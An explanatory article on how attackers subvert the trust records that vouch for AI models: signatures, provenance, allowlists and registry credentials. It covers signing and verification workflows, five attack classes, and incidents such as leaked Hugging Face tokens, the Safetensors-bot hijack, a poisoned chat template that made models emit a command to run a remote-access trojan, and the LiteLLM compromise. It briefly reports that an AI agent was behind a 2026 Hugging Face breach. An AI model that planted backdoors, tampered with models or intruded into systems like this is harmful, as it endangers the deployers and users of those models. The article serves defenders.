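# Attacks on the registries that vouch for AI models: signatures, provenance records and deployment allowlists

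## What do model signatures, provenance records and allowlists record?

A trained AI model is a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and smaller ones hold settings, such as the template that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. Developers publish these files in registries, services that store and serve models or records about them. Hugging Face, the best-known public registry (or hub), holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). A company that downloads one of them has usually never met the people who made it, and the files arrive through computers that those people do not control. The company cannot tell by looking at the files whether they are the ones the maker released.

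A serving system may check a stored statement, called a trust record, before it loads a model. This can be a signature, which shows who approved the files; a provenance record, which describes how they were made; an entry in a public log; or an entry on a list of approved models. An attacker who cannot get a bad model past this check can try to corrupt the trust record, or the account or build system that produces it, so that the check approves the wrong model.

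### Why open models have a supply-chain problem

The case for putting such records on open models, which anyone can download, rests largely on a comparison with ordinary software. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that an open model reaches its users through a supply chain much like that of an open-source package, and that attackers have already exploited it. Training corresponds to the software build, the model hub corresponds to the package registry, and training data counts among the dependencies, the outside components that go into the product. An intruder can attack both chains at matching points, from the source and the dependencies through the training run or build and the upload to the user's choice of what to download.

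Researchers have found over a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face, impostors posing as reputable organizations, and 1,681 leaked access tokens, which could let anyone who found one upload files under someone else's name. A model's documentation offers no protection, because the publisher can write anything in it. Hugging Face offered a way to sign uploads, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2% of its models used it.

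The paper also presents the opposing view that other problems with open models are more urgent, the tools are still too unstable to deploy, and any workable protection would add too much overhead. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured the overhead on a large server, where hashing all 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes and signing took less than a second. Their case for urgency is weaker, because signatures would not have stopped everything on their list. Impostors can sign a malicious model under their own identity, and the signature will verify. The proposal is meant for detection. Publishers sign what they release, a public log records the signing events, and publishers who watch the log can spot releases they never made.

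### Three files and their digests

The model in the table has three files: the weights, a configuration file and a chat template. A hash function turns each file into a digest, a short string of fixed length that changes if any byte of the file changes. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a different file that has the same digest, so comparing digests is enough to check whether two files are the same, even if they are hundreds of gigabytes in size. In this example, somebody changed one word of the template after release. The digests are invented and cut to four characters; a real one in the common SHA-256 format has 64.

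| Item | Digest at release | Digest after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| Configuration | 90c2 | 90c2 |
| Chat template | b7e5 | 2d08 |
| List of the three digests above | c63b | 71fe |

The publisher signs the list, known as a manifest, with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The verifier checks the signature on the manifest, computes the digests of the files on its own disk, and compares them with the digests in the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guidance paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, counts the signature as valid only if every component matches.

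An attacker who edits only the template fails this test, because the template's hash is now 2d08 and the manifest lists b7e5. If the attacker also changes the manifest to list 2d08, the hashes match but the signature check fails, because the publisher signed the old manifest and signing the new one requires the private key. The weights match in both cases, so if the publisher had signed only the weights, the check would have missed the edited template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes such partial signing as common practice, with templates and configuration files treated as code that people keep adjusting after release.

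### From the training run to the serving cluster

Suppose a laboratory trains this three-file model, names it Heron and publishes it, and a bank decides to run it.

When training ends, the laboratory's training job computes the digests and signs the manifest. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source software signing service Sigstore, proposes that the job authenticate with a short-lived identity token and receive a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public append-only record of signing events. The system that ran the job can also write an attestation, a signed statement about an artifact. Provenance is an attestation that names the source, builder and inputs that produced the artifact. It identifies the artifact by digest, so nobody can attach it to other files unnoticed. The Coalition for Secure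 AI wants producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the files between the end of training and publication, and a signature made only at publication would cover the altered files.

When a laboratory uploads a model, the hub stores the files and the records, and it can verify the laboratory's signature or sign the model itself. NVIDIA signs each model version in its NGC Catalog as part of publishing, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes a prototype on Google's hub Kaggle that signed models automatically during upload. Automatic signing spares authors the effort that kept them from using earlier schemes. It also ties approval to the upload, so anyone who controls the uploading account would presumably get a signature too.

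The hub also records which set of files a name refers to. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard that grades how far people can trust a build's provenance, describes a registry as resolving a package name, whose meaning can change, to an immutable artifact. On SLSA's account, anyone who can change what consumers accept under a name is in effect the registry.

When the bank's engineers download Heron, they receive the latest version on the main branch by default, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. The laboratory, or anyone who has taken over its account, can change that branch at any time. To avoid receiving a changed version, the engineers pin the model, which means they request one exact revision by its full-length hash. A tag such as "v1.0" does not pin the model, because somebody can point the tag at a different revision. Bandit's *B615*,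 a rule in a program that scans Python code for security mistakes, lists downloads by version tag or branch among its unsafe patterns.

After verifying and testing Heron, the engineers copy it to the bank's internal registry, where the bank can add its own records, such as an attestation that its reviewers passed the model or an entry on the deployment allowlist. The allowlist contains the digests, names or signer identities of models that the serving system may load. If the bank fine-tunes or compresses Heron, the bytes change, the laboratory's signature no longer matches, and the bank has to sign the result itself. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports that enterprises rarely keep records of how they alter models after download.

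The last step is the serving cluster, the group of machines that runs the model. Before starting a requested workload, the cluster makes an admission check, which can compare the request with the allowlist. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) showed that the order of events undermines this check in KServe, a widely deployed platform for serving models. In the most common deployment pattern, the model is not part of the packaged software that the cluster examines. A helper program downloads the model after all admission decisions have been made, using a reference that can change, and does not verify it. An allowlist entry for Heron therefore approves a request for Heron without any check on the files that are downloaded later.

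### Four questions, and one that the records leave open

The records along this path bear on four separate questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A digest shows whether a model's bytes have changed, provided that the expected value comes from somewhere the attacker cannot write. A digest stored beside the model gives little protection, because whoever replaces the model can also replace the digest.

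A valid signature shows who signed a model, but someone must also decide whose signature counts as approval. The Coalition for Secure AI phrases every claim about a model "as attested by identity A", and leaves the consumer to decide whether to trust A before checking anything else.

Provenance describes how a model was made, and how far it can be trusted depends on the system that wrote it. At the lowest level of SLSA's build track, provenance only has to exist, and anyone can forge it. The next level requires a hosted build platform to sign it, and the highest also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. Many models come with no provenance. Cisco's toolkit, the subject of the Help Net Security report, can still compare the weights of two models to assess whether they share an origin, and it classified 107 of 111 test pairs correctly. The comparison doesn't show who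 trained a model or on what data.

The allowlist records which models the operator permits to run on its systems, a decision that belongs to the operator alone. A bank, for example, may refuse an authentic, well-documented model because of its license, or because it comes in pickle, a file format that can run code when a program loads it.

None of these records shows whether a model behaves well. A signing program computes digests of whatever files it receives, so a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, gets a signature just as valid as a clean model's. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and suggests attaching test results as signed claims. Such a claim shows who reported a score, but not whether the score is right or whether the test would have triggered a backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors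 in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about tools like Cisco's: "Attribution is not a certificate of benign behavior."

The gap is wider for models than for packages. SLSA favors tracing software back to its source because people can analyze code, though it does not cover malicious producers. Model weights are much harder to inspect. Even flawless provenance traces a model back to training code and data, from which a reader cannot work out everything the model will do.

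### Five kinds of attack on the records

*Forging a record* means producing one that the named signer or build system never issued. An attacker can forge unsigned provenance just by writing it, but needs a copy of the private key to forge signed provenance. Long-lived keys sometimes leak, and keyless signing addresses this risk by using a throwaway key and a certificate that expires within minutes.

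*Obtaining a genuine record for a bad artifact* does not require breaking the cryptography. The attacker gets the real signer, or the real build pipeline (the automated jobs that turn source files into a published artifact), to process files the attacker chose. In the SolarWinds attack on ordinary software, intruders planted an implant in the build platform that added malicious behavior during each build, so the company's own process produced the compromised product. An attacker can also obtain a genuine record with a stolen identity token, because the certificate service will issue a real certificate to a thief who presents the token before it expires.

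*Repointing a name* changes which files the name refers to and can leave every signature unchanged. If the bank pinned Heron, it is unaffected. If it requests Heron by branch, the next restart may bring in the new files. A signature check limits which files an attacker can substitute, but as Kliukovkin points out, any artifact that the allowed identity has ever signed will pass. An attacker who controls the storage can therefore substitute an older version or a different model from the same laboratory. The Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model is true of altered files, if the consumer verifies them, but not of substituted ones.

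In *editing the list*, an attacker adds the bad model's digest, name or signer to the allowlist, or rewrites the deployment request so that it specifies the bad model. Kliukovkin excludes this attack from his proposed defense, arguing that an attacker who can rewrite the specification can defeat any mechanism attached to the model files. Preventing it requires limits on who may edit the list or the request.

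*Evading the check* means getting the bad model to run without a working verifier checking it. The files may arrive by a route that no verifier covers, as in KServe's downloads. The attacker may alter a file that the signature omits, or alter files after verification, while they sit on a volume that other programs can write to. The attacker may also delete the signature from storage and rely on the verifier to log a warning and start the model anyway.

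## What does a valid model signature prove?

A valid model signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or account signed a list of files, and that the files on the user's disk match the list. It does not show whether that person had any right to release the model, so the user has to tell the verifying program whose signature to expect. Otherwise, an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account and pass the check.

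OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is the emerging standard for such signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release of its tool, model-signing, in April 2025. The tool supports several ways of signing, but whichever is used, it hashes the files and stores the result in the same format.

### From model files to a signed bundle

The tool first computes a digest of every file in the model's folder. It uses SHA-256 unless the publisher picks another hash function, according to Sigstore's documentation for *model_signing.hashing*. It can also split large files into pieces, of one gigabyte by default, and hash them in parallel, which is faster but makes the list of digests longer.

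The tool then pairs each digest with its file's path to build the manifest, and a single signature covers the whole manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if publishers signed each file separately, users could mix and match signed files. An attacker could then combine Heron's current weights with the chat template from an older release, and both signatures would verify.

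Next, the tool writes the manifest as a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for signed claims about a supply chain. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains, an in-toto statement has one or more subjects (the artifacts it is about), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). SLSA provenance has the same structure. A shortened statement for Heron could look like this, with the invented digests from the earlier example:

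| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Heron, root digest c63b |
| Predicate type | OMS model signature, version 1.0 |
| Weights file | SHA-256 digest 4f1a |
| Configuration file | SHA-256 digest 90c2 |
| Chat template | SHA-256 digest b7e5 |
| Files left out at signing | Git's own files |

The project's documents differ on what the subject is. Red Hat's guide to its build of the tool, *Model Transparency*, describes the subjects as a list of file paths and digests. Ralph Bean of Red Hat, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, describes a single root digest for the whole model, as in the table. Either way, the signature protects every file in the manifest.

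The tool signs the statement and stores the statement and signature together in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). It then puts the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds the material for checking the signature, such as a certificate. By default, the tool saves the bundle as a separate file called model.sig, which the publisher can store next to the model. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers a separate file because putting signatures inside models would require changes to an ever-growing number of model formats.

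### Key pairs, certificates and keyless signing

To check a signature, a user needs a public key and a reason to believe that the key belongs to the publisher. The three main ways of signing differ in where that reason comes from.

With a bare key pair, the publisher generates a private and a public key and gives users the public one. The public key has no name or expiry date attached, so users have to keep track of whose it is. A thief who copies the private key can sign models until every user stops accepting the public one. A publisher can reduce this risk by keeping the private key in a hardware device, which Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* lists as an option.

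A certificate attaches a name to a public key. A certificate authority, an organization that users already trust, signs the certificate, sometimes through a chain of intermediate certificates. Users need only the authority's root certificate, so the publisher can replace its signing key without sending them a new one. A publisher can also sign its own certificate, but then no outside party has confirmed the name. Red Hat notes that many organizations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

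The tool uses keyless signing by default. The publisher has no long-lived key to protect and instead proves its identity through an account or an automated job each time it signs.

| Method | What the publisher must protect | What the user needs beforehand | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | A long-lived private key | The publisher's public key | Sign until users drop the key |
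| Certificate chain | A long-lived private key | The root certificate and the expected name | Sign until the certificate expires or users learn that the authority has revoked it |
| Keyless | The account or job that obtains identity tokens | Sigstore's root certificates, the expected identity and its issuer | Obtain new certificates while in control of the account or job |

The choice also depends on where users run the model. According to Kliukovkin, clusters without internet access have to use keys or certificates because keyless verification requires a connection to Sigstore's public services. Red Hat's guide also describes private Sigstore deployments, which an organization can run itself.

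### What happens during keyless signing

Suppose that Heron's laboratory signs with an automated job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running build jobs. Signing takes five steps:

1. The job obtains an identity token from GitHub Actions. A person signing by hand would log in through a browser with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account.
2. The signing program generates a throwaway key pair and sends the public key, with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
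3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity in the token. The certificate also names the issuer, the service that created the token, and expires within minutes.
4. The program signs the statement with the private key and then discards the key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and certificate and returns a proof that the log contains them. The program stores the certificate and the proof in the bundle.

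The identity in the certificate is a piece of text, usually an email address for a person. For a GitHub Actions job, Red Hat's guide gives a web address containing the organization, repository, workflow file (the instructions for the job) and branch. The laboratory can therefore tell users to accept signatures only from the release workflow on Heron's main branch, which rules out signatures from its other repositories and its employees' personal accounts.

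Anyone with an account at a supported identity provider can get a certificate from Fulcio that correctly identifies them. Fulcio does not check the model or whether the signer has any connection to it.

### Checking a signature, in order

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends comparing the signer's identity with the organization's policy before checking the files. Before comparing the identity, the verifier has to establish that the certificate is genuine. For a keyless signature on Heron, the bank's verifier would do the following:

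1. Confirm that Fulcio issued the certificate, using root certificates that the bank already has.
2. Check the proof that Rekor recorded the signature, and confirm that the recorded time falls within the certificate's short life.
3. Compare the identity and issuer in the certificate with the ones that the bank expects.
4. Check the signature on the statement with the public key in the certificate.
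5. Compute the digests of the files on disk and compare them with the manifest.

Because of the second step, users can still verify Heron long after the certificate has expired. The certificate only had to be valid when the laboratory signed.

Red Hat demonstrated the last step on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model. It signed and verified the model, then deleted the configuration file and tried to verify the model again. The second attempt failed with the message "Signature mismatch", although the publisher's signature on the manifest was still valid and only the comparison with the files had failed. Version 1.1.0 of the tool explains the failure in more detail, which helps an operator distinguish a damaged download from a wrong signer.

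The check also depends on the program that performs it. Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool's change log, describes a bug in the command-line scripts, fixed in version 1.0.1. After a failed verification, the scripts could also report that verification had passed and exit with the code for success. An automated deployment job usually checks only that code, so it would have loaded the altered model. Operators can catch faults like this by testing their verifier with an altered model and confirming that the deployment stops.

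### How an attacker passes with their own account

Suppose an attacker can replace the copy of Heron that the bank downloads but has no access to the laboratory's accounts or keys. The attacker rewrites the chat template, deletes the laboratory's signature and signs the altered folder with a personal Google account. Fulcio issues a genuine certificate for the attacker's email address, and Rekor records the signature.

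| Check | Laboratory's Heron | Attacker's Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Fulcio issued the certificate | Pass | Pass |
| Rekor recorded the signature in time | Pass | Pass |
| The signature matches the statement | Pass | Pass |
| The files match the manifest | Pass | Pass |
| The identity is the laboratory's release workflow | Pass | Fail |
| The issuer is GitHub Actions | Pass | Fail |

A verifier that accepts any valid signature runs only the first four checks, so it would approve the attacker's model. The bank's records would still correctly identify the attacker.

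The bank has to name the issuer as well as the identity because an identity is only a name that some provider vouches for. Two providers could issue tokens for the same email address, and one might be careless about confirming who owns it. If the bank checked only the address, the attacker could get a token from the careless provider. Naming the issuer limits the check to the provider that the laboratory uses.

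The OMS tool requires both values to verify a keyless signature. Red Hat's guide explains that users must configure verification by hand because "there are no sensible defaults that can be used". The tool cannot determine who should have signed Heron.

An operator can still fill in these values badly. A script might read the signer's identity from the bundle and pass it to the verifier as the expected identity, so the comparison always succeeds. Copying the identity from the model's page on the hub is little better, because an attacker who controls the page can change it. The bank should get the identity through a separate channel, such as a contract or the laboratory's own website, and store it where the download process cannot overwrite it.

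Overly broad identity patterns are another source of error. Kyverno, which enforces policies on computing clusters, can check signatures on container images, the software packages that clusters run. In Kyverno's *image validating policy*, the sample configuration names GitHub Actions as the issuer, but its identity pattern matches a workflow in any GitHub repository. The sample illustrates the syntax, and operators should presumably narrow the pattern. If an operator copied it unchanged, an attacker could create a repository, sign from a workflow there and pass both the issuer and identity checks. The same mistake is possible with models wherever a verifier accepts patterns.

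A verifier needs a trustworthy copy of the signer's public key or certificate. Some bundles contain the signer's public key, but a verifier that relied on that key would accept anyone's signature. The OMS tool makes the user supply the key instead. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download its certificate from the same catalog service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or who compared it with a copy from elsewhere, would notice the change.

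A policy that checks only for the right signer will also accept the laboratory's other models and older versions, so Kliukovkin proposes that the policy specify the model's name and, where possible, its version. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the log shows who signed an artifact but not which registry distributed it. A model uploaded to two registries can have the same signature in both. Google (2025) presented signing during training as a guarantee for users, but only on the assumption that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised.

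### Files that a signature can leave out

An OMS signature can cover every file in a model, but it does not have to. By default, the tool leaves out the .git and .github folders and the .gitattributes and .gitignore files. These belong to Git, the version-control system that many hubs use, and should not affect how a model behaves.

Publishers can exclude any other file or folder inside the model's directory, and excluding a folder excludes everything in it. According to the documentation, exclusions are for files that do not affect the model's behavior or that the publisher will not distribute. The tool does not check whether an excluded file fits either description. If the laboratory excluded Heron's chat template, verification would not detect any edit to it.

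Since version 1.1.0, the tool has listed the excluded files in the signature, and it can skip them automatically at verification. Skipping them avoids false alarms but lets the publisher decide which files the user doesn't check. Users can read the list and reject a signature that leaves out a file the model needs.

Verification normally fails if the folder contains a file that is missing from the manifest. Version 1.1.0 added an option that lets users ignore such files, which is convenient when a folder also holds notes or other local files. An extra file does no harm if the program that loads the model opens only the files in the manifest, but if the program looks for files by name or format, an attacker might add a pickle version of the weights, which can run code, beside the safe version that the publisher signed.

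Symbolic links, which point to files stored elsewhere, cause an error unless the user allows them. The documentation also warns that signing and verification should use the same settings for all these options.

Developers of the tool are still debating whether a model signature should cover other trust records stored with the model, such as provenance or test results. Bean argues in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that it should not. People add these records throughout a model's life, often to the end of one shared file. If the laboratory's signature covered that file, the first test result the bank added would invalidate the signature on the entire model.

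In December 2025, Bean's *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* proposed leaving attestation files out of model signatures by default. An attacker could then delete the laboratory's provenance without affecting its model signature. Bean argues that users who care about an attestation should have a policy that requires it to be present and signed by a named identity. The change was still a draft in April 2026, when the project put it on hold to wait for a more general plan for exclusions.

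### Which publishers sign, and who checks?

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the large publishers in signing models. Since March 2025, it has signed all its NGC Catalog models with its own certificate. Its announcement shows the "Signed" badge on Meta's Llama 3.1, for example. The signature on that model therefore shows that NVIDIA published the files, and users rely on NVIDIA to have obtained them correctly from Meta.

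IBM offers keyless signatures for its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of possible breaking changes. The instructions specify both the signing address and the issuer, which is IBM's identity service. A signature from an attacker with a similar address at another provider would therefore fail the check.

The evidence from hubs that host other people's models is weaker. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) names Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but describes the upload-signing prototype there as an experiment. Each signature carries the uploader's identity on the hub, and access controls determine who can sign for an organization. The design requires the hub to issue the identity tokens, so someone who took over the hub could presumably sign as any of its users.

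According to Bean, Hugging Face had no feature for signing uploads with OMS in late 2025, although the OMS project planned to work with the company on one. Publishers can still upload their own signature files there. Meiklejohn and colleagues reported a low signing rate for the hub, but that rate comes from studies that predate the stable release of OMS, so it does not measure adoption of the format.

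The public examples had changed little by late 2026. In July, Kliukovkin cited NVIDIA's catalog as evidence of real adoption by publishers, and in October *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on quantized (compressed) models, cited the same catalog. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) classified the tool as alpha software, even though its first stable release had been announced six months earlier.

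A publisher's signature protects only the users who check it. Users verify signatures on their own machines, and Rekor records signatures rather than checks, so public records cannot show how many users verify. Under NVIDIA's instructions, a user has to install the tool, download the model, download the signature with a separate command, fetch the certificate and run the verification. The model works just as well for someone who skips verification. A "Signed" badge spares users this work, but they then have to trust the hub, and the badge proves nothing if an attacker controls the hub.

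Automatic signature checking is at an early stage. Kliukovkin reported that signature checks still had to be enforced manually when a serving system downloads a model. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced a program that verifies model signatures on Kubernetes, the standard software for running computing clusters. According to Kliukovkin, the program covers only workloads that operators label for checking and examines files already on disk.

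Speed is another obstacle, because a verifier has to read the whole model. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. They want systems to verify models before every use, since insiders can alter files after the first check, and they built a verifier that runs on graphics processors and authenticates models up to 269 times faster than their baseline. For downloads, Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140-gigabyte test file after it arrived added 53% to the delivery time, while hashing it during the download added less than 0.1%. Those figures don't include the time needed to check the signature itself, which Kliukovkin had not yet measured.

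## What can an attacker do with a stolen publishing credential?

A stolen credential lets an attacker change a model, or the trust records about it, without breaking any cryptography. The hub, signing service or cluster accepts the credential because it is genuine, and usually cannot identify who is using it. The damage depends on which credential the attacker has and on what the model's users check before loading it.

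### Credentials that can change a trust record

In the running example, the laboratory publishes Heron on a public hub and the bank runs it. The table lists credentials that would let a thief change what the bank loads. Each check in the last column works only if the bank or the laboratory set it up before the theft.

| Stolen credential | What a thief can do | Check that would still catch the misuse |
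|---|---|---|
| Repository write token | Upload new weights, replace the signature file and move the main branch | A pinned revision, or a signature check that names the laboratory |
| Organization administrator's session | Do the same in all the laboratory's repositories, add members and create new tokens | A signature check against an identity that the bank obtained outside the hub |
| Long-lived signing key | Sign any files as the laboratory, on any computer | A digest that the bank recorded earlier |
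| Build job's identity token | Obtain genuine certificates in the job's name until the token expires | A digest that the bank recorded earlier, or a log entry that the laboratory cannot match to a release |
| Write access to the registry's database | Repoint names, swap files and rewrite the records stored with them | Digests and expected signers that the bank keeps elsewhere |
| Write access to the allowlist | Approve any model or signer | A separate signature check that the list cannot switch off |

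A write token is a string that a program sends to the hub in place of a username and password. Anyone who copies it can usually use it from any computer until somebody revokes it. The thief cannot use it to sign files as the laboratory, except perhaps on a hub that signs uploads automatically.

An administrator's session gives wider access. After login, the browser keeps a cookie so that the user doesn't have to log in again, and a thief who copies it can get around multi-factor login. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI repository on Hugging Face delivered malware that collected session cookies and saved passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

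An attacker can use a stolen signing key for much longer than a stolen identity token, and can sign with the key without leaving a public trace. A stolen token lets the attacker obtain keyless signatures, which must appear in the transparency log but still verify after the token expires.

Attackers can sometimes gain control of a registry without stealing a credential. Techzine's *Software targeted in Hugging Face attack exploited again* reports that attackers used a login bypass in JFrog Artifactory, which companies run as an internal registry, to make themselves administrators. The first attacks came within days of the fix. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a public hub, reached some internal databases and service credentials.

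An attacker usually needs two credentials to get an altered Heron past a bank that checks the laboratory's identity, one to upload the files to the hub and one to sign them. The laboratory loses this protection if it keeps both credentials in the same build job, because an attacker can then steal them together.

### A stolen write token and four users

Suppose an employee of the laboratory leaves a write token in public code, and a thief uses it to replace Heron's weights. The weights' digest changes from 4f1a to e63d, and the main branch now points to a revision containing the thief's file. The configuration and chat template stay the same, so the model loads normally. Four users then start Heron on new machines.

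| What the user does | Thief leaves the old signature in place | Thief signs with a personal account | Thief also has the laboratory's signing credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads the latest revision | Loads altered weights | Loads altered weights | Loads altered weights |
| Pins the original revision | Loads original weights | Loads original weights | Loads original weights |
| Accepts any valid signature on the latest revision | Refuses to load | Loads altered weights | Loads altered weights |
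| Requires the laboratory's signature on the latest revision | Refuses to load | Refuses to load | Loads altered weights |

The first user gets the thief's weights without any error message, even if nobody at the company had decided to update Heron.

The second user is safe until they update the pin. If they choose the newest revision without checking who made it, they load the thief's weights too. Pinning also doesn't help anyone who started with a bad revision.

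The danger to a user can depend on which revision they download, as a case from November 2026 shows, although the publisher in that case was malicious from the start and needed no stolen token. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes two models with a Windows remote-access program hidden at the end of the model file. On November 26, the publisher edited the chat template so that the models began every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. A user who had pinned an earlier revision would have kept the program without the command, while one who fetched the latest revision would have received both.

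For the third user, the outcome depends on whether the thief also replaces the signature file, which the same write token allows. Even a signature from the thief's personal account would pass this user's check.

The fourth user rejects that signature, so the thief would have to steal a signing credential as well to get the altered weights accepted.

When the fourth user's check fails, Heron doesn't start and stays down until someone restores the repository or finds a clean copy. For a bank, an outage is usually better than running altered weights. The second user also avoids the outage. A bank can get both benefits by pinning a revision it has tested and checking the signer each time it changes the pin.

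### Three early warnings from Hugging Face

The 1,681 leaked tokens that Meiklejohn and colleagues cited come from a November 2023 search that Lanyado (2023) described in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*. Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso, searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for strings in the format of a Hugging Face token, then queried the hub to find out whether each token still worked, who owned it and what it permitted.

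The working tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, 77 of them for organizations' repositories. Lanyado demonstrated the access by creating a model repository called "test" in Meta's Llama organization. The tokens also allowed changes to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, so a thief could have tampered with other people's training data. Many of the organizations revoked their tokens on the day Lanyado reported them.

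In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed how one stolen token could have affected far more repositories. Hugging Face ran a bot that converted models from pickle-based files into Safetensors, a format that stores only the model's numbers. Anyone could ask the bot to convert any public model, and the bot would send the model's owner a pull request, a proposed change for the owner to accept or reject.

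To convert a model, the bot had to load it, and loading a malicious pickle file runs the attacker's code. The researchers submitted such a file and got the conversion service to contact a server they controlled. Code running in the service could read the bot's token, so an attacker could have copied it and proposed changes to any repository on the hub under the bot's name. The researchers stopped before taking the token.

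Owners still had to accept each proposal, but they had good reason to trust an official bot that offered a safer file format. HiddenLayer found that Microsoft and Google had accepted changes from it. An attacker could also have tampered with the service to alter models as it converted them. The researchers tested that attack only on their own imitation of the service, where the altered code survived a page refresh.

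The third case was an actual intrusion. Hugging Face Spaces hosts applications built around models, and developers store the tokens these applications need as "secrets" on the platform. In 2024, Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* reported unauthorized access to the platform and a suspicion that the intruders had accessed some of these secrets. The company revoked a number of Hugging Face tokens among them.

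### What has changed since

Hugging Face responded to the Spaces intrusion by making fine-grained tokens the default. The owner can limit such a token to particular repositories and actions, so a thief may be able to do much less with it. SC Media reported that the company also removed tokens shared by an organization, which had made it harder to trace who did what, and added a key management service for Spaces secrets. It planned to retire the older read and write tokens.

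Hugging Face now also scans for exposed secrets, but many still get through. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public AI applications on Hugging Face and two other platforms, using data from September 2024 to December 2025. It found 3,418 different tokens and keys written into code or packaged software. Of these, 125 were Hugging Face keys, and most of the rest were for other services.

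Leaked tokens spread because developers often build applications on top of someone else's packaged software, and any token inside it is copied too. Gu and colleagues found that an official application from Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, contained a Hugging Face token for Replicate's account. The same token was also in the packaged software of 76 other applications.

Some applications leaked secrets that their developers had stored in the recommended way, because the programs printed them in logs that anyone could read. An automated search flagged 936 possible cases. The researchers checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed 94, so the number of real leaks is much lower than 936.

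In the largest recent count, GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, found that Hugging Face keys leaked more than 130,000 times on GitHub in 2025, about the same as in 2024. GitGuardian counted leaks over a full year, whereas Lanyado counted only tokens that still worked during one month, so the nearly eightyfold difference between their totals doesn't measure how much the problem has grown. The steady yearly total suggests that the platform's changes have not stopped developers from publishing their keys, although each leaked key may now permit less.

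### How thieves harvested credentials in 2026

Besides finding tokens that developers publish by mistake, thieves can put malware into tools that developers and build jobs use, and collect the credentials it finds. The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 is a well-documented example. LiteLLM is a software package, not a model, that lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface, so the machines that run it often hold valuable keys.

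The attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build job ran without pinning its version. On March 24, the scanner copied the token the job used to publish on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. A Python security advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduced, also traces the malicious releases to a token exposed through Trivy.

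The attackers then appear to have bypassed the build pipeline and uploaded two malicious releases directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. During that time, anyone who installed the package without specifying a version could receive one of them, including people who unknowingly installed LiteLLM as a dependency of other software.

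The malicious code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and keys for logging in to remote machines. It also searched environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include registry tokens. Willison (2026) lists further targets, such as saved logins for Git and Docker. A thief could use some of these credentials to change trust records. For example, a Kubernetes token with enough permissions could let the thief change a cluster's rules about what may run.

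Estimates of the breach's reach are large, but they don't show how many credentials the thieves later used. The Next Web (2026) reported that the breach potentially exposed 500,000 credentials and that Meta froze its AI data work afterward. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the reach at more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines.

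Users who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM were unaffected, as were users of its official Docker image, which pins its dependencies. A provenance check could also have caught the malicious releases, because the official pipeline had not built them, but only if LiteLLM had published provenance for its normal releases and users had required it. LiteLLM made a similar check afterwards, comparing its earlier releases with the source code to confirm that they were clean.

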